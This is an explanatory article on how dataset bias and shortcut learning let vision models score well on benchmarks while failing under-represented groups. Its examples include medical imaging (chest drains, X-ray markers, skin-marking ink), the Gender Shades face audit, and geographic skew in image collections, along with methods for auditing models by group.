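# Unnoticed dataset bias in vision models and the harm to people the benchmark left out

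## How a good benchmark score can hide failures

A vision model can score well on a benchmark and still fail a particular group of patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Most of the pneumothorax cases in the X-rays already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The model did far worse on patients without a drain than its overall score suggested, and these untreated patients are the ones who most need a diagnosis.

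Developers build a vision model from a training set, a collection of images that each have a label recording the answer, such as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". They then score the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images used to compare models. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the images in a dataset and the images the model will be used on. The same dataset can therefore suit one hospital and be badly biased for another.

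The model gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system reports a finding or a match. The false negative rate is the share of people with a condition whom the system misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags. In face recognition, a false positive is a match between two strangers. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

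Plain accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms together, which can be very misleading when disease is rare. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, give about 1% as the expected prevalence of breast cancer at the usual starting age for screening. At that rate, a program that called every mammogram normal would be about 99% accurate and miss every cancer. Their own model, at its chosen threshold, missed 34% of suspicious images and wrongly flagged 34% of normal ones. Its AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a clinic has to choose one, and two groups with the same AUC can have quite different miss rates at that threshold.

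### What the average leaves out

Suppose that 95% of a benchmark's images come from group A and 5% from group B, and that a model is right on 97% of A and 70% of B. Its score is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 70, or 95.7%. At a clinic where half the patients belong to each group, the same model's accuracy is 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 70, or 83.5%. Group B was under-represented in the benchmark, meaning that its share of the dataset was much smaller than its share of the people the model would serve. The 27-point difference in error rate between the groups is a fairness gap. It existed on the benchmark too, but had little effect on the score because only one twentieth of the images came from group B.

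A developer who watches only the average score can make the hidden failures worse. If a new version gains one point on group A and loses ten on group B, the benchmark score rises to 96.1% while accuracy at the clinic falls to 79%. Something like this happens in practice. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for deciding which version of a model to keep. Across six datasets, keeping the version with the best overall accuracy left accuracy for the worst-off group an average of 15 points lower than the best available choice would have. On CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection, the gap was about 31 points. Choosing by accuracy on the worst-predicted label, which requires no information about groups, left a gap of under 2 points.

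Reporting results by group is the obvious remedy, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. A benchmark of 1,000 images in these proportions has 50 from group B, and 35 right out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 56% to 81%. Dataset bias is also only one possible cause of a gap between groups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that in chest X-ray audits, an apparent demographic gap may reflect case mix, if one group has more of the findings that are hard to detect. Its remedy is to sample the same grid of findings and labels for every group.

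### Four ways bias gets in

The dataset may include few or no people from some groups. A feature of the image may happen to correlate with the label, as the chest drain did. Labels may be wrong more often for one group than another. Cameras or scanners may also record groups differently.

Missing people and misleading features are easy to confuse, because both produce a good average and a bad result for somebody. A link between an image feature and a label that holds in the dataset but has no stable basis outside it is a spurious correlation, and a decision rule built on one is a shortcut. Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show how a shortcut arises. They split an image x into core features, such as the signs of the disease itself, and attributes a, which cover everything else: the drain, the scanner, the patient's sex. The probability of a label y is then

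P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the disease, and the last is how common the label is. The middle factor compares how often the attribute occurs with this label to how often it occurs overall. If the attribute is unrelated to the label, this factor equals 1 and has no effect. In an invented example, 5% of X-rays show pneumothorax, 80% of those show a drain, and 10% of all X-rays show a drain. The middle factor is then 8, so a drain raises the probability of pneumothorax from 5% to 40% without any evidence from the lung. For a patient with no drain, the probability falls to about 1%, which is enough to produce the failure in untreated patients.

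A dataset perfectly balanced by sex, age and race could still have a drain in most of its pneumothorax images, so checking that balance would not reveal this shortcut. Collecting more images in the same way would only add more drains. To find the shortcut, a tester needs images of collapsed lungs without drains and of drains without collapsed lungs. A tester can find under-representation by comparing the people in the dataset with the population and measuring errors in each group.

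The effect of a repair also depends on the kind of bias. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 image and text datasets. On datasets where spurious correlation dominated, rebalancing only the final decision layer raised accuracy in the worst-off group by 8.1 points. Where the main problem was that some groups were rare, the same step gained nothing, and rebalancing the earlier layers, which learn the image features, gained 1.1 points. Where some groups were absent from training, both approaches lost 0.4 points. A plausible explanation is that a network that uses a shortcut has often learned the right features as well but weights them badly, while reweighting can't supply images of groups missing from the training data.

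Label bias means that errors in the recorded answers differ from group to group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of software that extracts labels from radiology reports less reliably in some languages than in others. They also simulated label bias in eleven pairings of a medical dataset with a patient attribute, relabelling 25% of one group's positive cases as negative to imitate underdiagnosis (calling an ill patient healthy). They then tested the models trained on this data against correct labels. Performance did not drop significantly when the group was hard to recognise from the image, because the model had to apply one rule to everybody and the correct labels outnumbered the bad ones. The harm to the mislabelled group grew when it was easy to recognise, since the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for that group.

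Differences in how data are recorded are perhaps the hardest to correct. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) describe two regions where doctors refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of the same disease. The disease then looks different in each region, and a model can base its predictions on the local scanner's artefacts. The researchers doubt that any general fix exists beyond collecting better data.

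They argue more broadly that the data alone cannot show which repair is right. A model should use age when it looks for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, because age is a real risk factor. In skin images, race may track the diagnosis only because some groups have less access to a dermatologist, in which case a model should ignore it. Both datasets show a higher rate of disease in one group, so someone has to know how the images came to be in the dataset to tell the two cases apart.

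### Why nobody notices

The usual safeguard is to test a model on images held back from training. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training images, but the held-back images come from the same hospitals, scanners and annotators, so they share the same flaws. Jones and Glocker note that even a "perfect" model, with no errors on test data that matches its training data, would reproduce the bias. An external test, which uses data from a place or source that contributed nothing to training, can reveal the effects of distribution shift, a change in the people, equipment, disease rates or labelling between training and use.

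Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that image datasets also usually lack group labels, and that most existing labels record an annotator's impression rather than what the person in the picture reported. Even good records cannot reveal every failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that an audit by recorded attributes misses failures that depend on properties of the image signal, because clinical logs do not contain those properties.

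That leaves looking at the pictures, and people turn out to be poor at this. In 2011 Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, proposed a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 training images from each of 12 popular collections and trained a simple classifier to name the collection an image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, this should be nearly impossible. The best classifier reached 39%, against 8% for guessing. When they cropped the images down to cars alone, from five collections, it still reached 61% against 20%. (Most members of their own labs scored over 75%, but on an easier version, matching collections to their three most distinctive images.)

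The differences between collections affected ordinary recognition. Models trained to identify images containing cars averaged 53.4% precision on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Torralba and Efros suspected several causes: which images people select, how photographers frame them, how annotators label objects, and how narrow a range of images without the object each collection contains.

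Researchers responded with much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of naming the dataset an image came from, using three of these collections: YFCC, which comes from the photo site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. They trained a modern neural network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It named the source correctly 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%. As a control, they drew three sets at random from YFCC alone, and accuracy on new images stayed at chance, so the networks were detecting real differences between the collections.

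Twenty volunteers, all with a machine learning background, then tried 100 images each. They could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. They averaged 45.4%, and only two passed 50%.

Researchers disagree about what the networks had found. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained new classifiers on reduced versions of the images. Accuracy was 73.2% with only object outlines, 63.8% with one-sentence captions, and 48.5% with the average colour of each image. They concluded that the collections differ substantially in content and in the shapes of objects.

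Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the effect to image size. Resizing every picture to a common format leaves faint traces of its original resolution, and the collections differ in typical resolution. The researchers gave 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels square, to three networks trained to identify which collection an image came from. The networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to DataComp, where that size is common. Networks trained only on the distortion left by resizing scored 88% to 89%, slightly better than with the real pictures. When the researchers instead had software group images by content, without telling it which collection each came from, the groups matched the collections only 46.95% of the time.

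The textures are convincing evidence that resolution is a strong cue. The grouping result is weaker evidence that content hardly differs, because software that sorts pictures by their most obvious differences can miss a real but subtler one. Saleknia and Sabokrou do find some differences in content, with more people and interiors in CC, more product shots in DataComp, and more outdoor scenes in YFCC. The dispute is of limited importance to anyone who relies on a model, because a network can use traces of resolution as easily as differences in subject.

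None of this measures harm to a group of people. Liu and He separate social bias from poor coverage of the visual world, since a collection of furniture photographs may be free of social bias and still represent the world very badly. But the same invisible signatures appear in medical images. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify which of four public chest X-ray collections an image came from, using 100,000 images from each in a common size and format. They cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the upper corners, where markers usually sit. Their best network scored 99.28 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed and wrongly assigned images. It scored 98.96 when everything but the lung and heart region was removed, and 88.62 on bare organ outlines. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial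 Intelligence* (2025), which ran a similar test, attributes such signatures to scanners, image processing and text markers.

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues show how a model could use an image's source as a shortcut. Their network could tell which of three mammography collections an image came from with an AUC of 0.9998, even after all the images had been prepared in the same way. They then added cancer cases from two outside collections to the training data of a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. Every normal image still came from the programme, so an image's source became a clue to its label. On the programme's own test images, AUC fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, and the share of suspicious images missed rose from 34% to between 45% and 47%. They think the model shifted towards detecting the source instead of the disease. The results are consistent with that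 explanation, but the first experiment proves only that the source was detectable. The outside cancers were also more conspicuous than those a screening programme typically finds, which could explain part of the drop in performance.

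## Comparing the benchmark with the people the model will see

Someone deciding whether a model suits a particular clinic can start by comparing the clinic with the benchmark, without running the model. They can list the clinic's country, its patients' age, sex, skin tone and ancestry, the make of scanner or camera, the lighting, and how common the disease is there, then look for the same facts about the benchmark. If the two differ a lot, the benchmark score is weak evidence of how well the model will work at the clinic.

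Disease rate is on the list because it changes how likely an alarm is to be right. Suppose a model finds 90% of ill people and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. On a benchmark where half the people are ill, 90% of its alarms are right. In a clinic where 1% are ill, 1,000 patients produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is right. Disease rates vary widely between benchmarks, from 0.2% to 59.5% among the datasets for testing tuberculosis software listed in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026).

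A model's performance can also vary with the equipment used. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, describes a program that found 65% of lung nodules on scans from GE machines and 69% on scans from Canon machines. Its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient, depending on the manufacturer. Only 3 of the 20 products came with any such comparison.

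### Gender Shades

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined two face benchmarks then in use. IJB-A was a US government set of public figures that its makers intended to be geographically diverse, and Adience was a set for testing gender and age classification. Buolamwini and Gebru rated one photo of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience.

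Checking combinations of attributes revealed more than checking each one separately. Adience is 52% female, so it would have passed a check of sex alone, but only 7.4% of the people in it are darker-skinned women. In IJB-A the figure is 4.4%.

Buolamwini and Gebru then built a benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They wanted many women and a wide range of skin tones, so they chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) with a high proportion of women in parliament. A dermatologist decided the final skin types. The researchers inferred sex from names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance.

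In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial programs that label a face male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives each group's share of the three benchmarks and the percentage of its members that each program mislabelled.

| Group | IJB-A share | Adience share | Parliament share | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
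| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's overall error on the parliamentarians was 12.1%. With the same error rates in each group, it would have been about 5% on a benchmark with IJB-A's make-up. Error rates broken down by skin type alone would also have misled a buyer of the Face++ program. Its error was 16.5% on darker faces, but it mislabelled hardly any darker-skinned men and more than a third of darker-skinned women.

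Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality could explain the differences in error rates, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent and included both lighter and darker faces. The error rates for darker-skinned women in this group were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and Microsoft made no errors on anyone else. This is good evidence that photo quality wasn't the main cause. But the comparison groups were small. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, and zero errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate as high as 12%.

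Skin colour itself may not have caused the programs' errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data. None of the companies described that data. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites later experiments in which skin type by itself had a minimal effect on the result.

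These figures are error rates for sorting faces into male and female, though people often cite them as error rates for face recognition. The programs did not identify anyone, so the 34.7% figure does not measure how often police software would mistake one woman for another.

All three companies released new versions within about seven months of being told of the results. By August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups on the same portraits had fallen from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Programs from two companies that the original test hadn't covered did much worse. Amazon's mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men. IBM had announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, but it counted only the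 answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. On the real test, the rate was 17%. The programs did improve on these portraits, but anyone could rebuild the benchmark from its published description, so some of the gain may not carry over to other photographs.

### Where the photographs come from

Most large collections of everyday photographs don't record each picture's country, so researchers have to infer it from web addresses and surrounding text. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues did this for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images in *No Classification without Representation* (2017). More than 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%. In ImageNet, the collection behind many of the advances in image recognition in the 2010s, about 45% of the pictures they could place came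 from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The pictures that researchers can place may not be typical of the rest, but only an extreme difference would overturn the pattern.

To see whether this affected performance, the researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images for certain labels, including "bridegroom", from a community they identified with. A model trained on ImageNet tended to label the bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. When the researchers mapped which parts of each picture had most influenced the model, the maps highlighted the face in every case they looked at, which suggests that the model wasn't simply mistaking embroidered clothing for metal. The raters found the images through web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so the search may have left out the least familiar-looking pictures and made the test too easy.

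In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial systems and one trained on public data, using photographs of 117 types of household object. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection made by photographers in 264 homes across 54 countries, which records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. An answer counted as correct if a human judge thought any of the system's first five guesses matched the object.

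Accuracy was about 10% lower in homes with incomes under $50 a month than in homes with incomes over $3,500, and all six systems showed this pattern. It was about 15 percentage points lower for objects in Somalia or Burkina Faso than for objects in the United States. Guesses for a bar of soap in a Nepalese home included "cheese" and "bread", while those for soap beside a British sink included "toiletry" and "soap dispenser". Objects looked different and appeared in different surroundings. For example, a toothbrush is harder to recognise in a home without a bathroom.

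The researchers offer two explanations. Common training datasets contain few scenes from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers usually gathered pictures by searching for English words. Searching Flickr for the same word in Hindi and English brings up visibly different pictures. A developer who added more Indian photographs by searching in English could therefore still miss much of what Indian homes contain.

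Some of the apparent errors on poor households' possessions may come from the labels. In Dollar Street, "refrigerator" can mean a pot that a poor family uses to keep things cool, and a system that answers "pot" is arguably right. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the collection to address this. An object under the heading "bed" becomes "straw mat", with a description of its use, "object used for sleeping". CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, still scored better on richer households, but describing objects by their use narrowed the gap.

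These figures don't reliably indicate the error rates of models on sale in late 2026. The commercial systems in the household test date from February 2019, and CLIP is older than most models a buyer would now consider. More recently, Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that handle text, images, audio and video on different tasks, comparing accuracy by age, gender, skin tone, language and country of origin. Differences between groups were generally smaller for images and video than for audio, where some were large. This is encouraging for vision, but the tasks included identity checks and recognising activities, and good results on them don't show that a model can recognise soap in Nepal.

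### When the records are missing

In medicine, the comparison often can't be completed because nobody has published the benchmark's demographics. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity. Commercial products are little better documented. Walston and colleagues collected 545 published tests of 252 radiology products. Of these tests, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, but only 77 also reported the product's results for the same groups, and only 8 did so for race or ethnicity.

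The review found no evidence that reporting had improved. The estimated odds that a study would include results by group rose 4% a year, but the uncertainty ranged from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Funding by the manufacturer made no detectable difference. The search ended in November 2024, so the review can't show whether reporting has changed since.

Without results by group, a reader can only calculate the worst case that the overall result allows. Let S be a product's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it finds, and let x be the group's share of the ill patients. If every missed case belonged to that group, its sensitivity would be

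S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, whose sensitivity averaged 84% across the tests they collected. Women were 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of the datasets that reported their share, and sensitivity for a group that size could be zero. These figures use each group's share of all patients, so they assume that the disease is equally common in each group. The published average can't rule out the worst case, though it would be absurd to expect it.

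Publishing the missing results would help only if the groups were large enough. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs roughly 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 139, ill patients in each group. If one patient in ten has tuberculosis, the tester needs about 1,400 patients of each sex. Comparing men with women is about the easiest demographic comparison, but Walston and colleagues judge that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets are probably too small for it by this standard.

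### A benchmark built for comparing groups

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a Sony AI benchmark meant to supply such records for photographs of people. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants agreed to this use of their pictures, were paid, and can withdraw at any time. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and the records also cover skin tone, hairstyle, pose, lighting, weather and camera model.

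Africa supplies 44.7% of the images in FHIBE, compared with an estimated 3.0% in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. High-income countries supply 11.5% of FHIBE's images, compared with 89.1% of COCO's. This makes FHIBE useful for measuring how models perform on groups that other collections nearly omit. However, it also means the overall FHIBE score doesn't describe a model's performance on any actual population, and a buyer in Europe, which supplies 4.4% of the images, has much less relevant data.

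Even this collection has few images for many combinations of attributes. Sorting by age group, pronoun, ancestry subregion and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of 9 images per group. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the combinations on which models did best and worst, they kept only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons. Models more often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. There were many exceptions. One face detector did best on a group of lighter-skinned women with Asian ancestry, but another did best on a group of lighter-skinned women with African ancestry.

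Collecting data this way is expensive. The FHIBE team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, of which they kept about a third, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That seems affordable for a large company that needs a test set, but a training set of millions of images would cost far more. The pictures are also tidier than those on the web, with people usually close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Models did better on FHIBE than on web collections for many tasks, so a low error rate on it may understate how often a model will fail in use.

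### Choosing the categories

The result of any comparison depends on how the tester sorts people. Self-report is usually the best source for ancestry, gender and age, since an annotator who guesses them from a photograph may be wrong. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns rather than gender identity because pronouns are less private, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. Annotators can also choose only from the categories they are given, and Dehdashtian and colleagues note that computer vision studies have often treated gender as having two values and race as a short list.

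The case for self-report is weaker for skin tone, because the image depends on how the skin looks. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race partly for this reason. People who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones, so a benchmark could include many of them and still leave out those with the darkest skin. Default camera settings also tend to expose lighter skin better.

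The Fitzpatrick scale is fairly coarse for this purpose. Three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white, so it distinguishes poorly among everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru judged skin from photographs, without the instrument and questionnaire that a proper assessment uses, so they merged the six types into two to reduce the effect of one-step errors. The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades and was designed to cover darker skin better. It should distinguish skin tones that the Fitzpatrick scale groups together. But using ten shades leaves fewer people in each group, and poor lighting can mislead an annotator on either scale.

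Skin tone is also a poor substitute for ancestry. In FHIBE, groups defined by both showed much larger differences in performance than groups defined by only one. Part of that may be chance, since dividing people by both makes the groups smaller and their results more extreme, but the finding is still a reason to record both where privacy allows. Which matters more should depend on the model's purpose. Skin tone clearly belongs in a test of software that diagnoses skin disease from photographs, but it has little direct bearing on a chest X-ray, where ancestry, sex or the referring hospital could still matter.

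Country of birth is often available in official records, but it can be a misleading stand-in for skin tone. In the parliamentary portraits, all of the Senegalese members had darker skin and all of the Icelandic members had lighter skin, but 20.8% of the South African members had lighter skin. Treating South Africa as a darker-skinned group would therefore have misclassified about one in five of its members. The choice of countries can also leave out whole regions. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that an earlier US government test of gender classification used country of origin to stand for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

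### What a matching benchmark does not prove

Even when a benchmark has the right mix of people, a model's errors can differ between groups. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites work by the Pew Research Center, which trained a series of models to tell women from men using equal numbers of each. Every model was somewhat better at recognising one gender than the other. Adding people from a neglected group may therefore not reduce the errors for that group, so the effect should be tested in each case.

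Even when a benchmark has the right mix of people, its photos may differ from those the model will see. Face verification models, which check whether two photos show the same person, were less accurate in FHIBE for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in hairstyles within that group. A benchmark with the right number of women could still miss the problem if each woman wore her hair the same way in every photo.

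Software that detects people in pictures was more accurate for people with darker skin in FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin in another benchmark, FACET. One of the detectors did worse when parts of the body were hidden. Among FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, the researchers found no statistically significant difference by skin tone. A tester who matched either benchmark to a local population by skin tone alone could have reported a fairness gap that depended largely on how much of people's bodies was visible.

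## Finding image cues that stand in for the disease

A benchmark can match a clinic's patients in age, sex and skin tone and still reward a model for recognising something other than the disease. Suppose a developer pools chest X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A treats very ill inpatients and has 340 pneumonia cases in 1,000 X-rays. Hospital B has 10 in 1,000.

During training, the model estimates the probability that each image shows pneumonia. The training program computes a penalty, which is larger the lower the probability the model gave the correct label, and adjusts the model slightly to lower the average penalty. This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a prediction from bad ones.

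The standard penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the model gives every image the overall pneumonia rate, 17.5%, the average penalty is 0.464. If it learns to distinguish the hospitals, perhaps by the style of a metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, it can give 34% to every image from A and 1% to every image from B. This reduces the average penalty by a quarter, to 0.349, without the model learning anything about lungs.

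The AUC goes up too. Take a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without. The first comes from A with probability 340/350, and the second comes from B with probability 990/1,650. Both are true in 58.3% of pairs, and the model ranks those pairs correctly. In another 40.6% of pairs both images come from the same hospital and get the same score, which counts as half a success:

AUC = 0.583 + 0.5 × 0.406 = 0.79

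Inside either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

A real model would probably combine the marker with some evidence from the lungs. The odds of pneumonia are about 51 times higher at A than at B, so the same lungs could get very different scores at the two hospitals. This can be reasonable, since a doctor who knew that pneumonia was rare at B would also be slower to suspect it there. But relying on the marker is a mistake if the hospitals differ only in how they label X-rays, or if the model is used at a third hospital where the marker doesn't help predict pneumonia.

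### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found almost this situation in real data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (pneumonia rate 34.2%), the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, or NIH (1.2%), and a network of hospitals in Indiana (1.0%). They trained one model on Mount Sinai images, one on NIH images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images as an external test. They also scored a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital system's pneumonia rate. The table gives the AUCs. Within any one hospital system, the rule's AUC is 0.5 because every patient gets the same score.

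| Model | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Trained on both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital's pneumonia rate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

Inside each hospital, the model trained on both hospitals did about as well as a model trained on that hospital alone. Most of its apparent advantage in the pooled result came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A developer who saw only the pooled result would think the model was excellent. Pooling the data made the internal score very misleading, but it didn't obviously make the model worse, since the model had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana.

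To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals. The model trained with a 5% rate at both hospitals had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from the same mix and 0.732 on images from Indiana. The model trained with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH had an AUC of 0.899 on new images from its own mix and 0.641 on images from Indiana.

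This is strong evidence that unequal disease rates inflated the internal score. The evidence that they lowered performance on the Indiana data is weaker, because that data included only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Some of the difference in disease rates may also have come from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

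### Markers, drains and ink

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this type, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 older X-rays from NIH.

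Their networks did well on held-back images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers trained on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives came from the same region, and tested on the first dataset. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it wasn't only because the disease was harder to see in the Spanish X-rays.

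They directly tested one suspected cue, the small marker that technicians put on an X-ray to show left or right. Its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had as large an effect.

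The chest drains that made a pneumothorax model look better than it was (Oakden Rayner's 2022 doctoral thesis on medical AI includes that study) are harder to catch than markers, because marker styles are local while doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on a cue like this may do well in other hospitals but be of little use in an emergency department, where patients haven't yet had a drain inserted. Checking for this failure directly requires a record of which X-rays show a drain.

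Skin images have a similar problem with ink, because doctors often mark a suspicious mole with a surgical pen. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, drew on the skin beside them, and photographed them again. They also cropped the images to remove the ink.

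Of the 107 harmless moles, the classifier wrongly flagged about 17 without ink, 58 with ink, and 3 after cropping. It missed one melanoma in the unmarked images and none in the other two sets. Because the same moles appeared in every set, differences between patients can't explain the result. The researchers suspect that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training, but they didn't test this.

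The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 when ink was present. Ink raised the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike, which left their ranking mostly intact but pushed enough harmless moles over the threshold to triple the false alarms. A buyer who compared only AUCs could easily have missed that increase.

### How tests for shortcuts can mislead

An external test alone can't show whether a model uses a shortcut. A model may do badly at a new hospital because the cases there are milder or labelled differently, and it may do well while still using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If either is linked to the disease in both places, a shortcut based on it will work in both. Positioning also differed between positive and negative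 patients in both of their datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which is reasonable, but they didn't measure that share directly.

Another common test is to train a network to predict which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues' network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Within Mount Sinai, a second network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers later learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

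However, a network may be able to detect a cue that the diagnostic model doesn't use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) cites work on clinical tasks in which models often encoded a patient's age or sex, but this didn't always make their predictions unfair. A simple extra check is to compare the pooled AUC with the AUC inside each hospital, as in the table above. This requires only a record of where each image came from and enough cases at each hospital.

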